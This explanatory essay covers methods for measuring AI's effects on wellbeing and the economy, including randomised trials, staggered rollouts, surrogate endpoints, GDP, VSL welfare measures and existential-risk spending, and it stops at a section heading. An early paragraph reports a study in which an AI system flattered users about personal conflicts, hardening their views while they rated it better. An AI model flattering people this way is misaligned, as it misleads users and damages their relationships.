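In 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI reported a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or voice versions and to different kinds of conversation, then measured loneliness, time spent with other people and emotional dependence on the chatbot. People who used it for longer each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent. But participants chose how long to talk, so this link may exist because lonely people talk to chatbots more.

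Everyone in that trial used a chatbot, so it could compare one version with another but not chatbot use with none. To estimate the overall effect on wellbeing, researchers would have to randomly assign regular users to stop or continue, as others have done with social media, and follow both groups for much longer than four weeks.

Shorter experiments can still detect specific harms. Tech and Social Cohesion describes a study in the journal *Science* of people who discussed real, unresolved conflicts with an AI system. When the AI flattered them, they became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better, so a satisfaction survey would have favoured the flattering version.

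## Showing that AI caused the change and that the change helps

As the flattery experiment showed, a higher rating doesn't always mean that an AI system has helped. An improvement in a proxy is evidence of benefit only if AI caused the change and the change makes people's lives better. Evaluators need separate evidence for each condition.

### Comparing people with and without AI

Researchers define a causal effect by imagining two results for each person. *Y*ᵢ(1) is the result person *i* would get with AI, and *Y*ᵢ(0) is the result the same person would get at the same time without it. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. The average effect of AI is

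average effect = mean of [*Y*ᵢ(1) − *Y*ᵢ(0)]

Nobody can observe both results for the same person, so it is tempting to compare people who use AI with people who don't. That comparison mixes the effect of AI with something else:

users' mean *Y*(1) − non-users' mean *Y*(0) = effect on users + [users' mean *Y*(0) − non-users' mean *Y*(0)]

The part in square brackets is selection bias, the gap that would exist between the two groups even if nobody had AI.

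Selection bias was substantial in *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), a well-known study of 5,172 customer support agents at a large business software company. Some agents received an AI tool that suggested replies during chats with customers. They resolved an average of 2.5 problems an hour with the tool, compared with 1.7 for agents who never received it. But they had already been resolving 2.0 an hour without it, so 0.3 of the 0.8 difference existed before they received the tool.

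The bias can also make AI look worse than it is. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an AI assistant for customer service staff at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Before it was introduced, the staff who went on to use it most had lower customer ratings and took longer over their chats. Anyone who simply compared heavy users with light users would have blamed the assistant for some of those differences.

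Alibaba avoided the problem by giving the assistant to 2,895 randomly chosen agents for four weeks in early 2024 and withholding it from another 3,045. Without the assistant, the two groups should have performed alike apart from luck, so the selection bias is close to zero. Agents with access identified the customer's problem about three seconds faster (8%) and finished chats about six seconds faster (1%). Customers rated them 0.042 points higher on a five-point scale.

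These are the effects of having access to the assistant, which is different from using it. On an average day, agents used its suggestions in about 29% of their chats. A rough estimate of the effect of using it in every chat is

0.042 ÷ 0.287 ≈ 0.15 points

This division is valid only if the assistant has no effect on agents who ignore it. Ni and colleagues checked this in the 18% of agents who had access but never used it, and found no significant effect. The larger figure also applies only to agents who would use the assistant if given access. A firm deciding whether to buy licences for everyone needs the smaller figure, because some staff won't use the tool.

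Evaluators can't always randomise, and the alternatives need stronger assumptions.

| Design | What evaluators compare | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | People whom chance gave AI, and people whom it didn't | People stay in their groups, and AI for one group doesn't affect the other |
| Staggered rollout | The change among people who get AI, and the change over the same period among people still without it | Both groups would have changed equally without AI |
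| Before and after | The same people or office, before and after AI arrives | Nothing else changed |

A before-and-after comparison is the easiest method and usually the least reliable. Phone waiting times fell after Social Security moved 1,000 staff to the phones in July 2025, but in a before-and-after comparison the drop would have looked like the effect of its phone bot. Randomisation has practical problems too, as METR found when programmers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI.

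### How a staggered rollout works

The business software company introduced its AI tool to agents at different times, mostly in autumn 2020 and the following winter. Each agent first had to attend a three-hour online training session. Only two people ran these sessions, and managers sent members of the same team to different sessions to avoid disrupting service. On average, 5% of a team's agents had the tool in October 2020, and 70% had it by January 2021.

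Agents who are still waiting for the tool show how performance would have changed without it. The simplest estimate is

effect = change among agents who got AI − change among agents still without it

A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the change among people without AI from the change among people who get it. For example, if agents who get AI go from solving 2.0 problems an hour to 2.5, while agents still waiting for it go from 2.0 to 2.2, the estimated effect is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 problems an hour.

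Ordinary learning accounted for much of what the call-centre comparison had to remove. Agents who never had AI went from solving about 1.8 problems an hour to about 2.5 after eight to ten months, a larger gain than the raw before-and-after difference among AI users. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted only for the date and the agents' location, AI seemed to add 0.47 problems an hour, or 23.9%. When they also compared each agent with that agent's own earlier record and adjusted for months of experience, the estimate fell to 0.30, or 15.2%.

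Managers decided which agents got the tool first, and if they chose agents who were about to improve anyway, 15.2% is too high. To reduce this risk, the researchers replaced each agent's own start date with the date the tool first reached the agent's team, which depends less on a manager's opinion of any one person. The estimate rose from 0.30 to 0.55 problems an hour. Favouritism therefore probably doesn't explain the gain, but the two estimates differ enough that 15.2% is too precise a measure of its size. Performance also jumped in the first month after agents got the tool. Because agents started in different months, a busy tax season or a new product could not easily have produced that pattern.

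On average, quality did not fall as work got faster. Chats shortened by 3.7 minutes from an average of 43 minutes. The share of problems resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, which was not statistically significant, and customer satisfaction hardly changed.

### When the comparison group loses

Randomised trials and staggered rollouts usually assume that giving AI to one person doesn't affect anyone without it. This assumption fails when people compete, and the study can then show a gain when there is none overall. Suppose 100 people apply for ten jobs, and a researcher gives a random half of them an AI tool that improves their cover letters. The AI users get seven of the jobs and the others get three. The trial shows that 14% of AI users found work compared with 6% of the others, a gain of eight percentage points. But employers filled ten jobs, the same number as they would have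 without the AI.

An experiment in France shows how to detect this. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2012), Crépon, Duflo and colleagues evaluated a programme that gave young, educated jobseekers extra help finding work. They randomly set the share of eligible jobseekers to be assigned to the programme in each of 235 local labour markets at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, then randomly chose the individuals within each market. Outcomes for jobseekers in the 0% areas show what happens when nobody nearby is assigned to the programme.

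In preliminary figures that Crépon and colleagues presented in 2012, unemployed men assigned to the programme were 5.1 percentage points more likely to find a lasting job than other unemployed men in the same areas. An ordinary trial would have measured only this difference. But the men not assigned to the programme were 3.9 points less likely to find a lasting job than men in areas without it. Compared with men in those areas, the men assigned to the programme gained only 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers found no such losses among women. They concluded that the programme as a whole had very little net benefit.

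Competition of this kind is probably a minor problem within the call centre, because customers' chats went to whoever was free and an agent who worked faster took nothing from the others. Any losses would come later and elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the company could handle the same number of problems with 12% fewer working hours. A comparison between its agents cannot show whether the company cuts jobs or whether customers respond to better service by asking for more help.

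Randomising whole towns or markets can measure such effects, but it needs many of them and gives less precise results than randomising the same number of people individually. It also fails if people compete across the whole country or online, because then the AI affects people in the comparison areas too.

### When a proxy can stand in for the outcome

The random assignment at Alibaba makes it clear that the assistant caused faster chats and higher ratings. It's less clear that customers got their problems solved. Across the experiment, 38% of customers came back with the same problem within three days, and access to the assistant did not significantly change that share. Customers did wait a little less and write less, but a manager would have been wrong to take faster chats as evidence that more problems were solved.

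Medical researchers have spent decades on this question, because waiting to see whether a drug prevents deaths can take years. They often judge a drug by a surrogate, a proxy such as blood pressure that they use in place of the final outcome. In 1989 the statistician Prentice proposed a test for when this is safe. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* sets it out as four criteria, which for an AI system become:

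1. The AI affects the outcome.
2. The AI affects the surrogate.
3. The outcome depends on the surrogate.
4. Among people with the same value of the surrogate, those with and without the AI have the same chance of each outcome.

In symbols, if *T* is the outcome, *S* the surrogate and *Z* whether someone had the AI, the last criterion is

Pr(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = Pr(*T* | *S*)

A surrogate can stand in for the outcome only if it captures everything the AI does to that outcome. The benefits office's pick-up time clearly doesn't meet this condition. Two callers may each wait ten seconds, one for a caseworker and the other for the AI agent, but if the AI gives more wrong answers, the second caller is less likely to get the money. The date on which the correct payment arrives comes much closer, because a pensioner who receives the right amount on 1 May can pay the rent whether a caseworker or the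 AI took the call.

The criteria are hard to use. Researchers can check them only by collecting data on the final outcome, which using a surrogate was meant to avoid. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the requirement that a surrogate capture the whole effect "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard". A surrogate that meets the criteria for one treatment may fail them for another. Even if settlement dates were a good guide to the effect of hiring caseworkers, the office would still have to check them for the AI agent, and perhaps again after a major update.

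Meeting the criteria doesn't prove causation either. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the criteria ignore common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose claimants who often log in to their online accounts are less likely to lose their homes, but only because people with settled lives tend both to log in more and to keep their homes. An AI system that sends reminders could then double logins without preventing any evictions. Some researchers use the term "causal Goodhart" for the error of acting on an indicator that accompanies an outcome without causing it.

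### How saving time can leave people worse off

A proxy can mislead even when it causes the outcome and no other factor is involved. Suppose an AI system saves three minutes on each simple case and adds one minute to each complex case, and there are equal numbers of both. Each minute is worth one point of welfare in a simple case and five in a complex one, where a delay might mean missing a court deadline. The system then saves an average of one minute per case but lowers welfare by an average of one point per case.

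| | Simple cases | Complex cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 3 minutes | −1 minute | 1 minute |
| Value of each minute saved | 1 point | 5 points | 3 points |
| Change in welfare | +3 points | −5 points | −1 point |

The average person saves a minute and loses a point of welfare, although saving time is good for everybody. Multiplying the average time saved by the average value of a minute gives 1 × 3 = 3 points, which even has the wrong sign. The correct formula is

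average change in welfare = average time saved × average value of a minute + covariance

The covariance is positive when the people who save the most time value it most, and negative when they value it least. Here it is −4, so the total is 3 − 4 = −1. A randomised trial that recorded only the average time saved would measure it accurately but still lead the office to buy a harmful system. Reporting simple and complex cases separately would reveal the problem.

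This is an example of the surrogate paradox, which *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes as a treatment improving the surrogate but worsening the outcome, even though a better surrogate goes with a better outcome. The paradox can arise because the treatment helps the wrong people, as in the table, because the treatment harms people in a way the surrogate doesn't capture, or because something else drives both the surrogate and the outcome.

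Both customer service studies contain a mild version of the pattern in the table. At Alibaba, the 20% of agents with the best ratings before the experiment got worse ratings with the assistant, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. Agents with lower ratings improved. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that customer satisfaction and the share of problems resolved fell slightly among the most skilled agents. If a company sends its hardest or most urgent problems to its best staff, a small loss there could matter more than a larger gain elsewhere. Neither study measured how much each solved problem was worth to the customer, so we can't tell whether this happened.

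### The heart drugs that raised deaths

The best-known case of the surrogate paradox involved heart attack patients. After a heart attack, many patients have extra, irregular heartbeats, and those who have more of them are more likely to die. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress irregular beats, reasonably expecting them to prevent sudden deaths, but the drugs killed some patients.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the theory in the late 1980s. Its researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and kept the patients whose irregular beats the drugs suppressed, about three-quarters of them. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue with a drug or take a placebo. The treatment had therefore already improved the surrogate, irregular beats on a heart monitor, in every patient in the comparison.

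NEJM Journal Watch gives the final results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths came from disturbances of heart rhythm, which the drugs were meant to prevent. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early.

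They could not explain how the drugs killed people. Irregular beats may have been mainly a sign of a damaged heart, or the drugs may have made fatal rhythms more likely while suppressing harmless ones. Either way, revealing the danger required a trial that randomised patients and counted deaths, because more data on irregular beats would not have shown it.

Few uses of AI are as dangerous as these drugs, and requiring a trial this large for every chatbot would be impractical. But the case shows that a plausible explanation may not be enough to justify a proxy, even when it is backed, as the doctors' was, by a strong correlation, a sensible mechanism and a treatment that demonstrably changed the indicator.

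### Medical costs as a stand-in for medical need

A proxy can also track the outcome well on average but badly for one group. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that US hospitals use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Hospitals want to find patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicts how much each patient's care will cost in the coming year. It uses cost as the proxy because insurers record costs in detail and sicker people's care usually costs more.

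The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. The software forecast costs fairly accurately for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were much sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

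Both findings can be true because access to care is unequal. Black patients received less of some kinds of care, so their care cost $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The software therefore gave them lower scores than equally sick White patients. To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the qualifying score with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally healthy at that score. These simulated swaps raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

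Changing what the software predicts removes part of the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new versions on the same data and got the following results for the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| What the software predicts | Share of all costs that these patients account for | Share of these patients who are Black |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 26.7% |

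The version that predicts illness is only moderately worse at finding expensive patients, but the share of Black patients among those it selects is nearly twice as high. A standard check of how accurately the software predicts costs would have favoured the other version, which is worse for Black patients. Doctors who saw the scores before deciding whom to enrol corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

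The same gap between cost and need can distort an evaluation. If an AI system lowers medical spending, an evaluator might count the savings as a sign of better health, but spending also falls when sick people go without treatment. The number of chronic conditions is a better proxy than cost, but it is imperfect because the programme is meant to help people, and the sickest patients may not be the ones an extra nurse would help most.

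### A proxy that held up better

Breast cancer screening is a more encouraging case, because researchers followed up the early measures with a later one. In Sweden, two radiologists normally examine each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to screening with AI support. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10.

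Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the early results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. In the AI group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no change in false alarms. Either percentage could overstate the benefit. Fewer readings save radiologists' time but could mean more missed cancers. Finding more cancers could mean overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that grow too slowly to ever cause harm. Women with such cancers go through treatment and worry for nothing.

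The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. These cancers tend to be more aggressive. If AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should appear between screenings, whereas finding harmless ones would not lower the rate. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the two-year results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

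| | Two radiologists | AI-supported |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 73.8% | 80.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the absolute difference was 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a range of 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The trial aimed to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and it narrowly succeeded. This is weak evidence that AI reduces interval cancers, but good evidence that hospitals can save nearly half the readings without missing many more dangerous cancers. The saving in labour here was therefore probably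 a real benefit.

The extra detection is harder to interpret. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the other (338 against 262), but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Without AI, the next screening might have found some of the other 65 cancers at a later stage. Others might never have caused harm, and chance may account for some of the difference. The types of cancer are mostly reassuring. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and screening with AI did not find more of the lowest-grade early cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless.

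The rise in sensitivity looks like independent confirmation but mostly repeats the detection result. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If AI had found the 76 extra cancers without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to

338 ÷ (338 + 93) ≈ 78.4%

That is about two-thirds of the reported increase, and it would have happened even if all 76 cancers were harmless.

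Interval cancers are themselves a surrogate for what patients care about, such as whether they die of breast cancer. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez points out that the trial did not evaluate long-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness. It also tested a single AI system in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists. The trial measured something closer to the final outcome than most studies of medical AI do, but measuring the final outcome itself will take years of follow-up.

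### Predicting long-term effects from early measures

The economist Susan Athey and colleagues developed the surrogate index, which combines several early measures to predict a long-term effect. Researchers first use older records to learn how the early measures relate to the long-term outcome. They then run an experiment, record only the early measures, and use that relationship to predict each group's long-term outcome.

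Suppose the benefits office wants to know whether its AI agent helps people keep their homes for a year, but has only one month of results. It has complete records for past claimants, and it randomly sends new callers to the agent or to staff.

| After one month | Past claimants still in their home a year later | New callers sent to staff | New callers sent to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim settled, no repeat call | 96% | 60% | 60% |
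| Claim settled, repeat call | 92% | 10% | 15% |
| Not settled, no repeat call | 88% | 15% | 10% |
| Not settled, repeat call | 80% | 15% | 15% |
| Predicted share still in their home | | 92.0% | 92.2% |

The index for each caller is the percentage in the second column. Averaging it over each group gives a predicted gain of 0.2 percentage points. If the office had used settled claims alone, the predicted gain would have been almost 0.6 points, assuming past claimants fell into the four rows in the same proportions as callers sent to staff. The agent settles more claims, but the extra ones involve repeat calls, which in this example often signal mistakes. Using both measures captures some of the harm that settlement alone would miss.

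*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions that the method needs. The first, unconfoundedness, holds here because callers are assigned to the agent at random. The second, surrogacy, is Prentice's fourth criterion applied to the whole set of early measures. Once the office knows about settlement and repeat calls, also knowing whether a caller spoke to the agent must not help it predict who keeps their home. This would fail if the agent also gave callers bad advice about eviction notices. The third, comparability, requires the relationship between the early measures and keeping a home to be the same for the new callers as in the old records. It would fail if rents had risen so much that a settled claim no longer covered them.

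Adding more early measures makes surrogacy more plausible but can't guarantee it. Hidden common causes are also a problem, because past claimants whose claims went smoothly may also have had savings or helpful relatives. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) proposes avoiding this problem by learning the relationship between early measures and later outcomes from many past experiments instead of ordinary records. A benefits office won't have the hundreds of experiments that a large technology company may have.

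The method has worked well in at least one business setting. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared an index's predictions with a company's actual revenue over 18 months. From the second month on, the estimated effects were indistinguishable from the true ones. Targeting customers based on revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing policy. The same kind of early data was far more useful once the researchers had learned how it related to the long-term result.

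Firms also use much simpler versions. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of how companies run experiments, describes the "autosurrogate", in which analysts use the short-term effect on a measure, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, as their estimate of the long-term effect on the same measure. An education researcher could do this with the AI tutoring trial in Sierra Leone, which measured a gain of 0.26 standard deviations days after the last lesson. If students in earlier tutoring programmes had kept half their gains a year later, the predicted gain after a year would be 0.13 standard deviations.

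The comparison is weak because those earlier students learned from people. Students who learned with a chatbot might forget more, or they might keep learning if they can still use it at home. Retesting even a few of the classrooms a year later would show whether the conversion factor was right, and the researchers could use the corrected figure for the next AI tutor.

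## Adding the gains up and forecasting them

Governments usually use GDP and productivity to estimate what AI is worth to a whole country, which a trial of one AI tutor can't measure. GDP is the value of the goods and services a country produces for final use in a year, and productivity compares output with the labour and capital used to produce it. Both leave out much of AI's benefit, and GDP growth can slow while people's lives get better.

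### What GDP records

AI's direct share of US production is still small, at less than 1%. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in the Bank of Canada working paper *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that AI computing generated about $251 billion of value in the United States in 2025, similar to the revenue of US airlines. Total US production over the past year was more than $30 trillion, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* (September 2026).

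| What happens | What GDP records |
|---|---|
| A company builds a data centre | The investment, minus imported equipment |
| A law firm pays for AI that drafts contracts | Only the price clients pay for the contracts |
| Someone subscribes to a chatbot | The subscription price, but not the extra value to the user |
| Someone plans the week's meals with a free chatbot | Nothing for the service |
| Income shifts from a firm's staff to its owners | No change |
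| A family hires a lawyer after an AI-assisted scam | The lawyer's bill, as an increase |

AI is hard to find in the national accounts. If a client pays a law firm $1,000 for a contract and the firm spends $50 of that on AI, GDP rises by $1,000, not $1,050, because the AI is an ingredient of the contract. If better AI improves the contract at the same price, GDP doesn't change unless statisticians adjust for quality. Statisticians also spread AI spending over dozens of industries, such as cloud computing and software, so no single line gives the total.

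Falling prices hide even more of the growth in AI output. US spending on AI computing rose about 2.4-fold in 2025, to $219 billion. The price of a given amount of text from a model of a given ability was falling by about 97% a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as much text. But models' answers had also become about 2.2 times as long, so Korinek and McKelvey count a dollar as buying 35 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 16 times as much useful output. By this estimate, the output of AI models grew by a factor of 2.4 × 16, or roughly 39, that year.

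AI's benefit didn't necessarily grow 39-fold, because the adjustment relies on models' benchmark scores, and someone who wants a recipe gains little from a model that can also do advanced physics. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the extra quality had passed straight into final products, it would have added 2 percentage points to US real GDP in 2024 and 4 points in 2025. They call this an upper bound and don't claim that the errors are big enough yet to change the headline figures much.

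Economists had similar worries about the internet and concluded that the missing value was real but too small to explain slow productivity growth. Korinek and McKelvey think AI could be different, because people could benefit from the internet only as fast as they could use it, whereas AI may increasingly do work without them.

### A problem that better data would not fix

Statisticians could in principle fill many of the gaps in GDP. GDP-B adds the value of free products, and other extended measures add cooking and childcare at home. But Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that even a perfectly measured GDP can be a poor guide to how well people live, because of how it combines old and new goods.

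Growth in real GDP is an average of how fast the supply of each good is growing, weighted by its share of spending. Suppose an economy produces only food, and the supply grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by 1% a year. People have plenty to eat, so they spend more and more of their money on concerts. Once concerts take half of it, real GDP grows by

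½ × 5% + ½ × 1% = 3%

In Trammell's example, everyone has as much food as they would have had without the quartet, and music as well. But growth has slowed, so real GDP is eventually lower than if nobody had invented the quartet.

The history of lighting shows the same shift in spending. Coyle notes that an hour of comfortable reading light took three hours of labour to pay for in the mid-nineteenth century and less than half a second by the late twentieth. Modern life depends on electricity, but generating it now accounts for only about 2% of UK GDP. Further improvement in something so cheap barely affects growth. If AI makes routine thinking as cheap as light, AI's share of GDP could shrink too, however much people depend on it.

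People usually live better in countries and decades with higher GDP, which is why GDP is trusted as a measure of prosperity. But measuring the benefit of AI requires comparing a country's future with AI to the same country's future without it. Trammell argues that GDP is only weakly related to prosperity across such possible futures. Trammell's examples prove that faster growth can go with lower welfare, but they don't show how often it will.

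### Inferring welfare from the price of risk

Alternatively, we can ask how much people would pay to stay alive. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the money people trade for small changes in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,370 a year for a job that kills, on average, one more of them each year. Together they accept $13.7 million for one expected death, so the VSL is $13.7 million, the figure the US Department of Transportation uses.

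Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, use the VSL to track lifetime utility, the total well-being someone can expect from the rest of their life. People with more to live for should demand more money to risk it. But people also demand more if money matters less to them. A millionaire may refuse $1,370 that a poor worker would accept, even if both enjoy life equally. So

VSL = lifetime utility ÷ value of an extra dollar

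Nobody can observe the value of an extra dollar, but interest rates show how fast it is changing. Suppose savings earn 5% a year and people discount the future by 1% a year out of impatience. They will go on saving until an extra dollar next year is worth about 4% less to them than an extra dollar now. Writing ρ for impatience and *i* for the interest rate gives the main result:

growth in lifetime utility = growth in VSL + ρ − *i*

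For the United States from 1940 to 2024, slides by Trammell and Jones give 6.0% + 1.0% − 4.7% = 2.3% a year, which compounds to almost a sevenfold rise. When they estimate past VSLs from incomes, the rise is about fivefold. The conventional method, which puts consumption growth into a fixed formula with strongly diminishing returns, gives about a doubling. Trammell and Jones attribute the difference to new and better goods, which give people more to enjoy even when they already have plenty of the old ones.

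This approach suits AI in one respect, because it needs no price index. Nobody has to decide whether a dollar buys 16 times as much AI as last year. The approach also counts free services, health and freedom, to the extent that they make people more eager to stay alive.

The answer depends heavily on the interest rate. The slides set it one point above the rate on Treasury bills, which are short-term US government debt. If the right rate is four points above, the fivefold rise becomes a fall of more than half. Each extra point of interest takes a point off annual growth, which divides the total by about 2.3 over 84 years.

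Another reason for doubt is that the version with the almost sevenfold rise shows lifetime utility falling by 0.5% a year since 1980, or by about a fifth in all. Yet Americans gained the internet and several years of life expectancy in that period. The fall may come from combining two sources, since the VSLs up to 1980 come from census research and the 2024 figure comes from the Department of Transportation.

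A higher VSL may also reflect a greater fear of death. If workers become more afraid of dying but don't enjoy life any more, they will demand more pay for dangerous jobs, and the formula will show a gain in welfare. Public alarm about AI could have this effect. And because the measure covers everything that changes in people's lives, isolating AI's contribution would still require an estimate of how welfare would have changed without AI.

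### Putting inequality into the number

GDP and the VSL formula both describe an average. Kandasamy (2026), in *GAGI*, proposes an index that falls when incomes become more unequal, meant as a warning signal for governments watching the effects of automation. GAGI stands for Gini-Adjusted GDP per Capita Index, and the formula is

GAGI = (1 − *G*) × real GDP per person ÷ consumer price index

with the result divided by its 2010 value. *G* is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it.

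The term (1 − *G*) contains a value judgement. Multiplying average income by it gives the average income of the poorer of two people picked at random, so an extra dollar counts for almost two if it goes to the poorest person, one if it goes to the person in the middle, and almost nothing if it goes to the richest. The UK Treasury's welfare weights have no upper limit, and they give someone on half the median income a higher weight than GAGI's formula gives anyone.

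The judgement also determines how much growth offsets a given rise in inequality. If average income rises by 10% while the Gini coefficient goes from 0.40 to about 0.45, (1 − *G*) × income stays the same. Someone who thinks this change leaves society worse off, or much better off, has no reason to judge the overall benefit by this index.

GAGI also has the technical flaw of adjusting for inflation twice. It starts from real GDP, which already has inflation taken out, and then divides by the consumer price index. If every price rose by 3% a year while real incomes and inequality stayed the same, GAGI would fall by almost 40% in 16 years, even though nobody would be worse off. Kandasamy replies that the two adjustments cover different baskets of goods, since GDP includes exports and machinery while consumers buy imports. That is a good reason to replace the GDP adjustment with one based on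 consumer prices, but not to use both.

The flaw affects the paper's main finding that GAGI has fallen further behind GDP in all seven G7 countries since 2022. Inflation was high in those years, so the gap would have widened even if inequality hadn't changed. Kandasamy does not claim that AI caused the widening, and has not yet recalculated the index with a single adjustment.

The alternative to an index is a dashboard, which shows output, inequality, unemployment and other measures side by side. A dashboard would show the 10% growth and the rise in the Gini coefficient separately, and readers could weigh them themselves. But a government with ten measures can usually find one that has improved, and a dashboard alone doesn't establish when to act. With an index, a government can set a threshold for action. Kandasamy uses 0.85 as an example but says each government should choose its own. Publishing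 the index together with its parts and weights would give most of the advantages of both.

### Counting one gain three times

Adding measures together causes a different problem. Suppose a firm prepares 1,000 tax returns a year, AI cuts the cost of each by $30, and competition forces the firm to lower its price by $25. The staff it no longer needs find equally productive work elsewhere.

| Measure | Amount | What it describes |
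|---|---|---|
| Cost savings | $30,000 | What the firm no longer spends |
| Consumer surplus | $25,000 | The part of the saving that customers receive |
| Increase in GDP | $30,000 | What the freed staff now produce elsewhere |

An analyst who added all three would report $85,000, but the gain is $30,000, of which customers get $25,000 and the owners keep $5,000. The three measures describe the same gain at different stages, so the analyst should choose one and add a second measure only for benefits that the first can't include. GDP leaves out the value of a free chatbot to someone planning meals, so the analyst can add that surplus to GDP. The analyst can't add all of the $172 billion survey estimate, because part of it is the value of help with paid work.

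### A small chance of catastrophe

Some of AI's possible harms are unlikely but enormous, and a total that leaves them out could have the wrong sign. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the VSL to the risk that AI kills everyone. US agencies use a VSL of about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

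which is more than the average American's share of a year's GDP, about $85,000. In an expected-benefit total, the analyst subtracts this amount from the gains.

Much smaller risks also matter. The average user in the March 2026 survey valued AI at $124.50 a month, or about $1,500 a year. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, an extra one-in-6,700 risk of dying each year would cancel that benefit.

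Jones mainly asks how much a country should spend to reduce the risk. If *s* is the share of GDP it spends, the best choice satisfies

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and value of life is the VSL divided by a year's consumption, which is about 180. Even if spending 1% more reduced a 1% risk by only 0.01% of its level, the right side would be 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%, so the country should spend nearly 2% of GDP.

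In the full model, a 1% risk arrives once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones counts only people alive today. Giving equal weight to one future generation of the same size raises the best spending level to 29.5% of GDP.

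These inputs are guesses, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different ones. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. For example, if spending could remove only a tenth of the baseline risk instead of half, the country should spend nothing. So a large risk justifies a large budget only if spending can reduce that risk enough.

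The probability of catastrophe is the hardest part to defend. Jones's 1% is lower than the median estimate in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which was 5% or 10% depending on the question. Raising the probability from 0.1% to 10% raises the loss from $10,000 per person to $1 million, a far bigger difference than any dispute about consumer surplus would make. AI might also save lives through better medicine, and by the same arithmetic a one-percentage-point fall in the risk of death is worth $100,000. In earlier work, Jones found that people could reasonably accept quite large risks from AI if it reduced mortality. An honest report would therefore give the total at several probabilities, and once without the catastrophe term to show how much depends on it.

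Anyone adding up the benefit to humanity also has to choose which value of a statistical life (VSL) to use outside rich countries. People with less money can pay less to avoid the same danger, so using each country's own VSL would make a death in Malawi count for much less than one in Texas.

### One formula and a tenfold disagreement

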